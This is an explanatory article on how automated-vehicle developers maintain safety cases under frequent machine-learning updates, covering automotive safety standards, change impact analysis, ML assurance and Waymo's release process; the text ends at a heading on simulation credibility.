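# Keeping the safety case current when machine-learning software in automated vehicles is updated often

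## Safety cases, automotive safety standards and frequent software releases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers of automated vehicles write one before they let a vehicle drive without human supervision, and they must keep it valid afterwards. Much of the software in these vehicles consists of machine-learning models, which engineers retrain on new driving data and redeploy to the fleet. Automotive safety standards were developed around products such as brakes and steering, which changed little after leaving the factory. It is still an open question how developers can keep the safety case valid when the software changes so often, and companies, researchers and authorities tend to favour different answers.

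### Automated driving systems and their learned parts

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, without human supervision. The driving task includes real-time activities such as steering, braking and watching other road users. It excludes strategic decisions, such as where to go (American National Standards Institute [ANSI], 2018). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 and reserves the term ADS for Levels 3 to 5. A Level 3 system may hand the driving back to a person, who must respond when prompted. A Level 4 system must bring the vehicle to safety on its own, and a Level 5 system would do so wherever a human could drive.

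Below Level 5, every such system has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the range of roads, speeds, weather and traffic its makers designed it for. The domain can be very narrow. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h.

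Developers use machine learning for perception (finding the pedestrian), prediction (estimating whether she will step off the kerb) and planning (choosing a path and a speed). They divide these jobs among models in different ways, and the divisions have changed over time. The robotaxi company Waymo began with many small models, such as one to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to tell when a light turned green. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this "modular spaghetti" and reports a move to fewer, larger models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one learned component fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes such as a burning car ahead, and a decoder predicts what others will do and proposes trajectories. In this design,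 a separate validation layer checks each trajectory before the vehicle follows it.

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi use a single end-to-end network that turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the bar Waymo wants for the whole industry favours the company with the longest record. Architecture matters for a safety case because engineers can test a separate pedestrian detector and make claims about it on its own, and such a component is harder to find inside one large network.

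### Claim, argument and evidence

A very small safety case might run as follows.

- Claim: within its ODD, the vehicle fails to start braking for fewer than 2 in 100,000 pedestrians in its path.
- Argument: it brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect the pedestrian, so a failure requires two sensors to miss the same person.
- Evidence: in 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors missed the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times.
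- Assumptions: the sensors fail independently of one another, and the 1,000 encounters resemble the traffic in the ODD.

The limit in the claim is only an illustration. The rest comes from a simplified example by Werling and colleagues. They estimate the three sensors' probabilities of a miss at p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. These estimates allow for the limited evidence from 1,000 encounters, so even the first sensor, which missed nothing, has a probability above zero. The probability that at least two sensors miss together is then p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃, or about 1.1 in 100,000. A developer who tested the finished vehicle as a black box would need around 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate, a hundred times the 1,000 encounters used here.

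That saving depends on the assumptions, including that the sensors fail independently. If fog blinds the camera and the lidar at once, multiplying their miss probabilities gives a figure that is far too low. The saving also depends on the software version. Once engineers retrain the camera's detector, the old count of misses applies to a model no longer in the car.

Real safety cases arrange many such claims in a hierarchy, often as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, use "safety argumentation" for the reasoning alone and "safety case" for the reasoning together with the documents it cites. They argue that developers of driver assistance could once simply collect the documents required by the standards, but that for an ADS someone has to show how each piece of evidence contributes to safety.

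### How much risk is acceptable

No vehicle is free of risk, so the automotive industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Applying this definition requires an acceptance criterion, which specifies the acceptable level of risk in words or numbers. *Risk Management Core* (2023), which maps out the vocabulary of risk in automated driving, defines a system as safe when the risk that remains after all safety measures is below that level.

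One common criterion is a positive risk balance, which requires automated vehicles to cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel et al., 2025), a review of research on rapid development of safe automated driving, reports that critics have asked how many fewer crashes are required and which human driver should be the comparison. It also cites an objection from Philip Koopman and William Widen, who study automated vehicle safety and law, that such a criterion may let risk shift from some road users to others.

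A validation target turns the criterion into something a team can test, such as a number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Suppose the criterion for a lane-keeping function is at most one failure in 1,000 hours, an example figure from Werling and colleagues. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, a team needs about 3,000 hours without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the function meets the criterion, since e⁻³ is roughly 0.05. That much testing is feasible, but for rare and severe crashes a team would need a large fleet and many years of driving. Engineers call this difficulty the approval trap, and it is why BMW's team estimated risk from components and simulation instead of relying on road testing alone.

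### What each standard covers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main documents. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers first define the system under analysis, called the "item", and its purpose. They then list hazardous events in a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) and rate each by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could control it. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers also set a safety goal for each hazardous event and derive requirements from it, down to individual pieces of hardware and software.

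The analysis takes the intended function as given and looks for departures from it. Werling and colleagues give potholes as an example of what this leaves out. If the item definition does not include slowing down on bad surfaces, hitting a pothole at speed is not a malfunction, and nobody derives a requirement to prevent it. Perception causes a different problem, because ISO 26262 expects engineers to resolve every error they find. For example, no current perception system is certain to meet a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre, and intensive testing will always turn up violations.

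Such cases fall under ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which deals with hazards that arise when a function is insufficient even though nothing is broken. ISO (2022) distinguishes gaps in the specification, such as the missing rule about potholes, from shortfalls in performance, such as the missed pedestrian. SOTIF work is iterative and continues after release, when findings from the field feed back into the design.

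The two standards fit together reasonably well when a human driver is available to intervene. A lane-keeping assistant needs a simple limiter on steering force to prevent a swerve too violent for any driver to correct, and the driver can correct a gentle drift. At Level 3 and above, that fallback is limited or absent, so much of the vehicle's safety depends on the perception software. ISO 21448 suggests that developers break an acceptance criterion for the vehicle down into targets for its components, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to do so. They propose their own framework for that step, which gives them some reason to stress the gap.

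ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), a guidance document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, adapts both standards to learned components. It provides a model of how errors in AI systems arise, a method for deriving safety requirements for these systems, and guidance on training data, testing and monitoring in use. It focuses on machine learning but does not cover any one method in detail, including deep neural networks. The drafters judged that AI applications vary too widely and change too fast for detailed requirements on the process or the product, so they concentrated on principles for building an argument specific to each project. Projects therefore depend more on their safety cases than they would under a checklist. The document leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle level and, as Werling and colleagues object, relies on someone having already worked out the component targets.

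ISO/TS 5083 deals with the automated vehicle as a whole. It applies to Level 3 and Level 4 systems, except those already in operation or under development when it was published (ISO, 2025). It extends the principles of ISO 26262 to vehicles in which, as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes, the driver is no longer the fallback. The specification replaced a 2020 technical report. It describes a layered safety case for the ADS and covers the choice of risk acceptance criteria. It also has sections on field monitoring and on managing changes while vehicles are in service, and an annex on AI.

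All four documents are under revision. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 remains current, but on 14 October 2026 ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of Part 8, which contains the rules on change management. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a presentation by the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, gave late 2027 as the likely publication date of the new edition, subject to change. The presentation also raises a difficult question for the revisers about what counts as the "item" once a few central computers run functions that used to run on separate control units. The second edition of ISO 21448 is at an earlier stage. ISO has listed it as a working draft since July 2026, so the 2022 edition still applies. ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision in December 2025, less than eight months after publishing it, and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

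### From the V-model to over-the-air updates

Automotive engineers usually picture development as a V. They work down the left arm from the product definition through requirements to detailed design, build the hardware and software at the bottom, and move up the right arm from tests of single units to validation of the whole vehicle. Each step on the right checks the work opposite it on the left. This model suggests that requirements are known at the start and that the safety case is added once the work is finished. Loba and colleagues report that this view is widespread in the industry. They prefer an older proposal by the safety engineer Tim Kelly, in which the safety argument exists from the start and is developed through preliminary, interim and operational versions.

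Software companies work in shorter cycles. In agile development, a team delivers in small increments and revises the requirements as it learns. With continuous integration, tools build and test each change automatically, and with continuous deployment they also release it. DevOps joins development and operation in one cycle, so that data from use shape the next release. For machine-learning models, this practice is also called MLOps. Over-the-air updates extend the cycle to cars, which download new software wirelessly, without a workshop visit. The aim of DevOps is continual improvement on what an organisation did before, not a particular speed, as Nouri and colleagues stress. They think a developer can pursue that aim with safety as a precondition.

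### Why the models keep changing

Automated vehicles encounter more kinds of situation on the road than any training set contains. A fleet that covers millions of miles a week will meet a one-in-a-million-miles event every week, and each such event may reveal a weakness in the software. At Waymo, a model called the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs. Engineers generate better behaviour for those scenes, train on it and test the result in simulation. The company deploys the new version only after its safety process has confirmed the absence of unreasonable risk. The models in the car are small "students" that learn from much larger "teachers", so an improvement to a teacher is deployed as a new onboard model.

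The vehicle's surroundings also change. When a new type of scooter appears or a city repaints its junctions, the data a model receives in use can drift away from the data it was trained on. Machine-learning engineers call this distribution shift, and it can make a model perform worse even if nobody has changed it. Developers also want to enlarge the operational design domain (ODD) by adding a city, a higher speed or heavier rain, and each addition brings scenes on which the existing model has had little or no training.

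Incidents force changes at short notice. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise severely injured a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits. Nouri and colleagues report that investigators found no hardware or software failure. They write that the vehicle had detected both the pedestrian and the car beside it, but responded poorly to the incident next to it and misinterpreted the scene after the crash. Fixing the problem therefore required a different design or different software, since there was no faulty part to replace.

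The standards do not forbid this kind of iteration. ISO 26262 allows engineers to return to earlier activities where necessary, as Loba and colleagues acknowledge, SOTIF is centred on feedback from the field, and ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on retraining, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment. The conflict arises because each release must meet acceptance criteria that apply to the vehicle in traffic. A retrained detector changes what the planner receives and hence how the vehicle drives, even if nobody has edited any other code. *DevOps Safety*, a position paper by Cassel, Beckman and other engineers from Swedish vehicle makers, suppliers and research groups, attributes the cost of assurance to this dependence of safety on how the whole system behaves in its environment. Every release of new or changed functionality therefore needs a complete and valid argument, and people still do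 much of the analysis behind it by hand.

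## What the standards require when a model is updated

Suppose engineers find from a robotaxi fleet's logs that its pedestrian detector sometimes misses road workers. Road workers crouch, stand half hidden behind barriers and carry tools that change their outline, and the original training data contained few images of them. The engineers collect and label images from construction zones, then retrain the detector. They do not change its output format, the tracker, the planner or the brakes.

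Under SOTIF, the retraining is a "functional modification", which a team must make when a weakness in the function poses too high a risk. The team updates the requirements to match and repeats the process from that point. ISO 26262 has its own rules for changes, and the work required by the two standards overlaps for most of the way to release.

### Change impact analysis and tailoring

ISO 26262 deals with changes in Part 8, clause 8. The team carries out a change impact analysis to find out which parts of the system and which safety documents the change affects, and how. Nouri (2026), in *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data*, places this analysis at the start of every development loop. ("DevSafeOps" is his word for DevOps with the safety work built in.)

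Retraining the detector affects more parts of the system than the one file that changed. The tracker will receive detections it never received before. The planner may slow down for workers it used to pass at full speed, or brake for a stack of cones that the new model misclassifies as a person. Nouri and colleagues point out in their 2025 review that the analysis must also cover the hardware, even when only software has changed. A larger network, for instance, may run too slowly on the car's processor.

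The result determines how much of the process the team has to repeat. ISO 26262 permits tailoring, which means omitting an activity or doing it differently on a stated rationale. *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment* (Nouri, Berger and Törner, 2022) explains that, under Part 2, clause 6, this rationale becomes part of the safety argument. The team must repeat the remaining activities and update the documents for them. For the road-worker update, the team could probably leave the fault analysis of the brake hardware unchanged. Skipping the planner's tests would be harder to justify, because the planner now acts on different detections.

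### Hazards, requirements and safety analyses

How far back the team has to go depends largely on whether construction zones were already in the ODD. If they were, the item definition stays the same. The team checks that the existing hazard analysis still holds, and hitting a road worker should already appear there as a case of hitting a pedestrian. But if the vehicle used to avoid construction zones and the new detector is meant to let it enter them, the item definition changes and the team has to reopen the HARA. It may find hazardous events nobody had considered, such as a worker waving the vehicle through a red light, or the vehicle stopping in a live lane because it mistakes a worker with a flag for someone about to cross.

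Hazard identification and evaluation, the SOTIF counterpart of the HARA, starts from the same item definition but leads to acceptance criteria and validation targets instead of safety goals. Any new safety goal or acceptance criterion leads to new requirements at lower levels of the design. Engineers also check the separate cybersecurity threat analysis, because a security mechanism can violate a safety requirement.

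At each level of the design, engineers look for ways in which it could violate those requirements. Three methods are common:

- Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event, such as the vehicle hitting a worker, and works down to possible causes. The detector may miss the worker, or the tracker may discard the detection.
- Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) runs in the opposite direction. Engineers take one failure of one part, such as the detector reporting a person where there are only cones, and follow its effects up to hard braking and a rear-end collision.
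- System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats the vehicle as a hierarchy of controllers. Engineers look for commands that would be unsafe if they were missing, badly timed or stopped too soon. Braking that ends when a worker steps behind a barrier would be one.

When the design changes, the team has to check the earlier analyses and redo any that no longer fit, which can produce further requirements. Nouri notes that engineers cannot explicitly trace how an error passes from one part of an end-to-end network to another, so they cannot apply FMEA to it in the usual way.

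### Evidence for the retrained model

Engineers cannot train a model directly from a requirement such as "detect road workers in time to stop". Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, covers the steps between such a requirement and a model that meets it. AMLAS is guidance, not a standard, and mainly concerns models that learn offline from labelled examples. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces documents, test results and part of the argument for the safety case.

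One worked example is a detector for stop signs. It must correctly detect a sign on the vehicle's path in 95 per cent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. It must report nonexistent signs in fewer than 1 per cent of frames and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. To derive such figures, engineers start with how many missed signs they would accept per 1,000 miles, perhaps judged against a careful and competent driver, and how many signs the vehicle will pass in that distance. The camera films each sign many times, so the vehicle can miss it in a few frames and still stop. The required detection range depends on the vehicle's top speed and how well it brakes on a bad road.

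The second stage turns these figures into a target score that machine-learning engineers can use, which in the example is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Mean average precision combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are correct and how closely its boxes fit the signs. It measures the fit in the image, while the safety requirement is in metres on the road, so the team has to justify the threshold.

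If one pedestrian in a hundred in the test data is a road worker, a model that misses every road worker but no one else still detects 99 per cent of pedestrians. The team therefore needs a separate requirement for detecting road workers. It also has to show that the model still detects everyone else, because retraining can change weights that the model uses to detect all pedestrians.

AMLAS sets four criteria for the data:

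- Relevance: the images should resemble what the vehicle's own camera will see where it drives. In the stop-sign example the images come from Germany and the vehicle will drive in Britain, so engineers must remove signs that British roads do not have. Workers' clothing and barriers would need the same check.
- Completeness: the data should cover the conditions the model must cope with. The example lists levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, and requires samples for every viable combination. Multiplied out, the list gives up to 1,728 combinations. Samples with heavy rain were too few, and synthetic images fill the gap.
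- Accuracy: people draw most of the labels by hand, so they need training and spot checks, especially for half-hidden objects.
- Balance: each class needs enough examples, even when it is rare on the road.

Engineers train many slightly different models and choose among those that meet the requirements. One model may miss fewer workers while another raises fewer false alarms, so the choice is a safety decision, and the team records its reasons.

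The chosen model is then tested on verification data that its developers had no part in collecting or managing. These data need not be balanced, and should over-represent hard but realistic cases, such as an obscured sign in fog at dusk. If engineers trained the model on the images in which the old detector missed road workers, they must find new images for verification. Mathematical proof can supplement testing for some properties. For example, it can show that a small disturbance to an image will not change the model's output. However, the available techniques do not scale to many of the large networks used in industry.

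Deployment can also change a model. To fit it onto the vehicle's computer, engineers may have to store its weights at lower precision. This can make the model less accurate, so they repeat verification tests on the target hardware. Paterson and colleagues state that the deployment stage applies to every update of the component as well as to the first release.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, give an idea of how much work this takes. They applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a simulator, and believe they were the first to use the method comprehensively without having devised it. They deliberately kept the ODD minimal, but the safety case still had 34 separate artefacts for one learned component. They also found that training on simulated images particularly limited the validity of the negative examples, the scenes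 from which a model learns what is not a pedestrian. This matters for a team that wants to fill gaps in its construction-zone data synthetically.

If the ODD stays the same, the developer could probably reuse the artefacts that describe the system and its surroundings for the retrained detector, but would need new artefacts for the new data, the new model and all the test results.

### Verification, validation and release

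A detector that passes its own tests may still make the vehicle less safe. Engineers therefore also test at higher levels, checking that each affected part meets its requirements and running regression tests to confirm that the new detector has not disturbed the unchanged parts. They usually test the software in simulation first, then on the real computer on a test bench, and finally in a complete vehicle, on a proving ground and then on the road.

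Validation tests whether the requirements were right and complete. Under ISO 26262, the team shows that the safety goals are adequate and that the vehicle achieves them. Under SOTIF, the team also searches for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of. Suppose a test vehicle repeatedly stops for a dummy in a high-visibility vest that a contractor has placed by the road. The team adds the scenario to the list of known hazards and either shows that the risk is acceptable or modifies the function again. Finally, the team estimates how likely the vehicle is to meet hazardous scenarios that are still unknown. An enlarged ODD makes this estimate harder, because hours driven elsewhere provide little evidence about construction zones.

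The team then updates the safety case by replacing the old evidence and revising any claim or reasoning the change affected, including the rationale for anything the team tailored out. An assessor who is sufficiently independent of the project reviews the work before the official release. SOTIF also requires a process for monitoring vehicles in the field to be in place by then.

### How long an update takes

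Few figures have been published on how long this takes, and most are practitioners' estimates. For a 2022 study, Nouri and colleagues interviewed eight people in the industry, including a verification engineer, a product owner and a solution architect. The researchers, two of whom worked at Volvo Cars, found them through their own network and at gatherings of automotive safety experts. In interviews of about an hour each, the participants described their main difficulties and then commented on a list the researchers had drawn up. They later confirmed the interview notes. The researchers combined the answers with standards, regulations and earlier literature.

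The practitioners report that a HARA takes several weeks to months, and that even a slight change to a function's speed range would require a revised or new one. Impact analyses are also slow, so companies tend to collect several changes and analyse them together. Batching saves effort, but a finished fix for road workers may have to wait for unrelated changes, and engineers wait longer for the road data they need for their next improvement. The study is good evidence of where practitioners feel the delay, but weaker evidence of how long it lasts, because it measured no actual projects and does not state how many of the eight gave the HARA estimate.

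Munk and Schweizer (2022) estimate in *DevOps and Safety?* that updating a safety case for a bug fix may take up to two weeks. Nouri and colleagues, who cite this figure in their 2025 review, add that a new feature or a larger ODD would take longer. The figure is compatible with the earlier estimate, since a bug fix need not reopen the HARA. If both are roughly right, the road-worker update could take a couple of weeks of safety-case work when construction zones are already in the ODD, and months when they are new to it.

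Testing alone can be much faster. The same review mentions that the robotaxi developer AutoX credited simulation and test benches with letting it update its software within two days. This is the company's own account of its tools, and it does not show how much of the safety case AutoX revised in that time.

The review is the broadest survey of these delays. It searched the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore, Scopus and Google Scholar for texts that mentioned safety, ISO 26262 or SOTIF, DevOps or MLOps, and automated driving, and kept those in English that discussed a difficulty or a remedy. One author screened the results, and a second checked every inclusion and a sample of the exclusions. According to Nouri's thesis, the review selected 59 of the 319 studies it screened and found 3 more by following citations, so its findings rest on 62. The article's conclusion refers to all 319 as "extracted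 studies". The review also covered the voluntary safety reports that developers had published through the US road-safety regulator.

They sorted the difficulties into 11 clusters.

| Cluster | What slows an update |
|---|---|
| Separation of safety and software work | Safety experts work apart from developers, and misunderstandings delay releases |
| Requirement updates | Each cycle adds, changes and removes requirements, and each change needs review |
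| Safety analysis methods | Engineers update fault trees, FMEA and STPA by hand and separately, so results can conflict |
| Software architecture | The architecture evolves more slowly than the software, and its documents go out of date |
| Verification and validation | Long test programmes do not fit short cycles, and rare events are hard to test |
| Operation | Vehicles meet conditions nobody foresaw, and models drift |
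| Safety argumentation | Safety cases are large, and one change can affect many claims |
| Certification and assessment | Review comes late and often involves outside parties |
| Change impact analysis and tailoring | Engineers must consider the whole system, even for a change in software alone |
| Tooling | Safety tools lag behind software tools and connect poorly with them |
| Effects across disciplines | Solutions for functional safety, SOTIF and cyber-security can contradict one another |

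The authors found 26 solutions to these difficulties in the literature. They report that no source they found disputed any of the difficulties or solutions. This offers limited reassurance, because many of the papers propose one remedy for one problem without comparing it with others, and the search terms favoured people already interested in combining DevOps with safety. The authors call for more work on how effective the solutions are. They also mention doubts in an industrial source about whether it is practical to treat any change as a change to everything, so there is at least some disagreement about how much to reassess.

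### What the standards demand and what company habit adds

Some of the delay comes from the standards, which require several steps before a change is released, however the company is organised. A team has to analyse the impact of the change, redo the affected work or justify leaving it out, test for side effects, validate the result, update the safety case and obtain an independent assessment.

Cârlan, Gallina and Soima (2021), in *Safety Case Maintenance*, observe that safety standards in several industries call for a process to keep the safety case current but give no specific guidance on how to do so. Companies do this work by hand, which they describe as expensive and prone to error. Practitioners in the 2022 interviews complained that it was hard to trace requirements to the evidence. Many companies write the argument as continuous text and keep the evidence in several unconnected tools,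 so someone has to search by hand for every passage that mentions the old detector. Researchers have proposed ways to automate part of that search.

Batching and leaving the assessment until the end are also habits, though batching is understandable when each analysis takes so much work. According to Nouri and colleagues, ISO 26262 recommends progressive assessments during development, but companies normally wait until the work is complete or nearly complete, then wait again for the assessor's comments. If an assessor had seen the data requirements for the road-worker images before training began, they could have raised objections while the problems were still easy to fix.

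ISO 26262 requires a team to check the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) whenever the item definition changes. The months teams spend on it are a matter of practice and partly reflect how much thought the task needs. In the 2022 study, the researchers concluded that every difficulty they identified involved intellectual work, which people must repeat for each change.

Better habits would therefore shorten an update, but they would not determine how much of the system a team should reassess. Industrial partners in *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (2019) wanted to update small parts of the safety case for each change request, to save time and money. *DevOps and Safety?* assumes that nobody can show that an updated function is safe without considering the entire system. A team can accept both positions if considering the whole system does not mean repeating all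 the work on it. For the road-worker detector, the team still has to decide which of the planner's old tests and the fleet's past miles count as evidence for the new version.

Developers have three main ways to handle an update, and most combine them. The first is to reassess the whole system at every release. The second is to reassess only what the change affects and reuse the rest of the earlier approval. The third is to rely more on data from operation, so that less of the safety argument has to be complete before the new detector is used on the road.

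## The case for reassessing the whole system at every release

Sivencrona (2025) argues in *Designing a Virtual Verification Machine for Safety Assurance* that verifying the software alone is not enough, because safety depends on how the whole vehicle behaves in traffic. A retrained detector could cause problems even when its detections are correct. For example, if it recognises road workers from further away, the vehicle may brake earlier than before, and a driver following closely may not expect it.

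A team that reviews only part of the system has to predict which parts a change affects. If it overlooks a connection, it also leaves out the test that would have exposed the mistake. A full evaluation does not depend on that prediction. After a change to the detector, for example, the team tests for rear-end collisions even if no one expected the change to affect them. Full evaluation matters most for learned components, because engineers cannot tell from the changed weights what the model will do differently.

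Deadlines also give managers a reason to keep the list of affected parts short, and a fixed rule to reassess the whole system removes that temptation. Nouri and colleagues cite Boeing, which put speed and competitiveness ahead of thorough safety work when it modified an existing aircraft to make the 737 MAX, leading to deaths and a worldwide grounding. Kodiak AI, a self-driving truck developer, argues in *Safety, first and always*, written about two years after the company was founded, that safety work goes best away from the pressure of milestones and demonstrations.

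The traditional drawback of a full evaluation is the time it takes. Developers have therefore automated much of the testing so that they can require a full evaluation before every release and still release often.

### How developers test a release candidate

Engineers first freeze a build, so that every later result applies to the same software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) defines Waymo's release candidate as a specified configuration of hardware and software on a particular vehicle for a particular use, such as ride-hailing. The review also covers the ODD, the cities and the scale of the deployment, because the same build may be acceptable in one setting and too risky in another.

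Engineers then run the build through a regression suite, a stored collection of scenarios with expected results. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, explain that Waymo takes scenarios from road and closed-course logs or writes them from scratch. In thousands of them, the vehicle must brake or steer immediately to avoid a collision. Waymo compares its software with a simulated reference driver who is unimpaired and watching the conflict. The pass mark varies between groups of scenarios, which helps keep good results with cars from hiding poor results with cyclists.

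To estimate how often a new build would crash in ordinary traffic, which selected scenarios do not show, engineers replay recorded journeys with the build in control and model how other road users would have responded. They count the simulated collisions at each level of severity and compare the rates with those of human drivers in similar conditions. By 2020 Waymo was simulating millions of driverless miles a day, and individual developers could run the evaluation themselves. Companies can also use simulation to rehearse specific maneuvers. Aurora simulated more than two million left turns before its software made one in the real world, according to Nouri and colleagues.

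Engineers repeat selected tests with a real vehicle on a closed course. Kodiak AI uses a dummy to test how its trucks respond to pedestrians. Waymo also uses closed-course tests to check its simulator, for example by comparing hard braking on the track with the same manoeuvre in simulation.

In supervised tests on public roads, a trained operator sits in the vehicle. If she takes over, engineers use counterfactual simulation to work out what would have happened without her, so they can distinguish a takeover that prevented a crash from one that was merely cautious. Webb and colleagues consider this evidence highly credible because the new software was actually driving until the takeover, but a developer can collect far less real driving than it can replay from logs. They think neither simulation nor real driving is sufficient by itself for a confident decision.

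### Waymo's twelve release criteria

Waymo's reviewers assess the candidate against twelve criteria.

| Criterion | What the reviewers assess |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether the team has completed its hazard analyses and verified the resulting safety requirements |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that have not |
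| Collision avoidance testing | How the ADS compares with the reference driver when another road user causes a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against human drivers and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | How often the vehicle stops improperly, becomes stranded or slows without good reason |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules in test scenarios and in real or simulated driving |
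| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance where serious injury is likely, and how often new scenarios of this kind turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible outcome of each bug, and whether the team has dealt with it |
| Risk management | Whether the team resolves risks above "very low" on time and with approval |
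| Field safety | Whether the company can detect new hazards in service and restrict or suspend operations |

The criteria overlap because, in Waymo's view, no single method covers every risk. If the road-worker update caused the software to miss workers, the problem could appear in the results for collision avoidance, predicted collision risk or vulnerable road users. A detector that mistakes cones for people would raise the rate of improper stops.

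*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains that the company looks at individual events as well as overall rates because a good average can conceal bad driving in a particular scenario. For example, a robotaxi could drive badly around road workers with little effect on its average, since they are a small share of the people it passes. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, 2026), the journal version of the 2025 paper, adds that developers could adapt the criteria to lower levels of automation if they also considered how people interact with those systems.

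### Who decides, and how they weigh the remaining risk

Three levels of the company take part in the decision. Each method has an owner, who writes and presents a report on the release candidate. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff considers all the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which Webb and colleagues describe as executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, makes the decision.

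The board approves the targets before the evaluation starts, so nobody should be able to lower them after seeing the results. Favarò and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a missed target delays approval. Reviewers combine the twelve results by judgement rather than by formula because, according to the 2025 paper, a complete numerical total of risks from so many sources is currently unachievable. No criterion has formal priority, although a single event has blocked an entire deployment.

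The board also decides how to deploy the release, and it can reduce the remaining risk in four ways:

- It can leave a condition out of the ODD, such as denser fog, until there is more confidence in the software.
- It can introduce the release gradually, with extra monitoring at first.
- It can cap the miles the fleet may drive.
- It can allot fewer miles to a city where conditions are less certain, for instance because heavy rain is more common there.

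Suppose the reviewers cannot rule out a rate of one serious collision per 10 million miles (an invented figure). With a cap of 1 million miles, they would expect at most 0.1 such collisions before the next decision. The cap limits the total harm while the company gathers more evidence, but it does not make any single trip safer. Excluding fog from the ODD reduces the risk of each trip, provided the vehicle reliably recognises fog and stays out of it.

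### What changes in the safety case

Waymo's safety case is largely an argument about this process. It is meant to show that the company's methods and governance, if applied consistently, will keep risk acceptable from the first release onward. The argument has a branch for each of the twelve criteria. A new build requires new results under every branch, but much of the reasoning can stay the same if the methods don't change.

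This makes frequent updates easier, but it relies heavily on the claim that the methods suit whatever the new software does. A method that worked for a separate pedestrian detector might miss something in an end-to-end network. Waymo arranges additional reviews for some large changes, such as a new set of sensors. It also judges the credibility of each method's evidence by how rigorously the team produced it and how much of the relevant ground it covers. People independent of those who run the methods write the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

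Even a full reassessment depends partly on choosing which updates to review and which evidence to reuse. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) commits the company to the same analysis for "safety-relevant software updates", new areas and new vehicle platforms, so someone has to decide which updates are relevant to safety. Reviewers also use data from earlier releases if they consider those versions' behaviour still relevant. Waymo's reassessment therefore covers the whole system but can include older evidence.

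### Practice at Kodiak, AutoX, Motional and Volvo

Kodiak's 2020 safety report, as summarised by Nouri and colleagues, says that engineers tested each week's latest build against the current stable version and replaced the stable version if the results showed a significant safety improvement. This comparison helps spot regressions, but it cannot establish that either build is safe enough. A gain in common situations may also outweigh a loss in rare ones in the overall results. Kodiak's test trucks had safety drivers then, so choosing a stable build was a smaller decision than approving one for driverless use.

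Kodiak has since added an estimate of absolute risk. *Kodiak advances autonomous driving safety validation with two new AI tools* (Awan, 2026) reports that engineers estimate how often a truck meets a given situation, how likely a collision is in that situation and how severe it would be. They compare the resulting collision rates with those of human drivers in similar conditions. They also calculate the uncertainty of each estimate, which shows where to test next.

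AutoX described its two-day update cycle in February 2020, so quick technical testing is not new. The slower part of a full reassessment probably comes after testing, when specialists write reports and senior staff discuss them. Waymo does not state in its papers how long its reviews take.

Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment* (2026) describes a similar mix of evidence behind the robotaxi developer's decisions: road tests, closed-course tests, simulation and detailed verification of safety-critical systems. Motional uses this process for new driverless milestones, which are larger steps than routine updates.

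Sivencrona, at Volvo, has proposed a "virtual verification machine" for automated driving systems that keep changing. The published abstract explains why the machine is needed but gives no results, so it is better evidence of what a manufacturer wants than of what such a tool can do.

### Credibility of simulation
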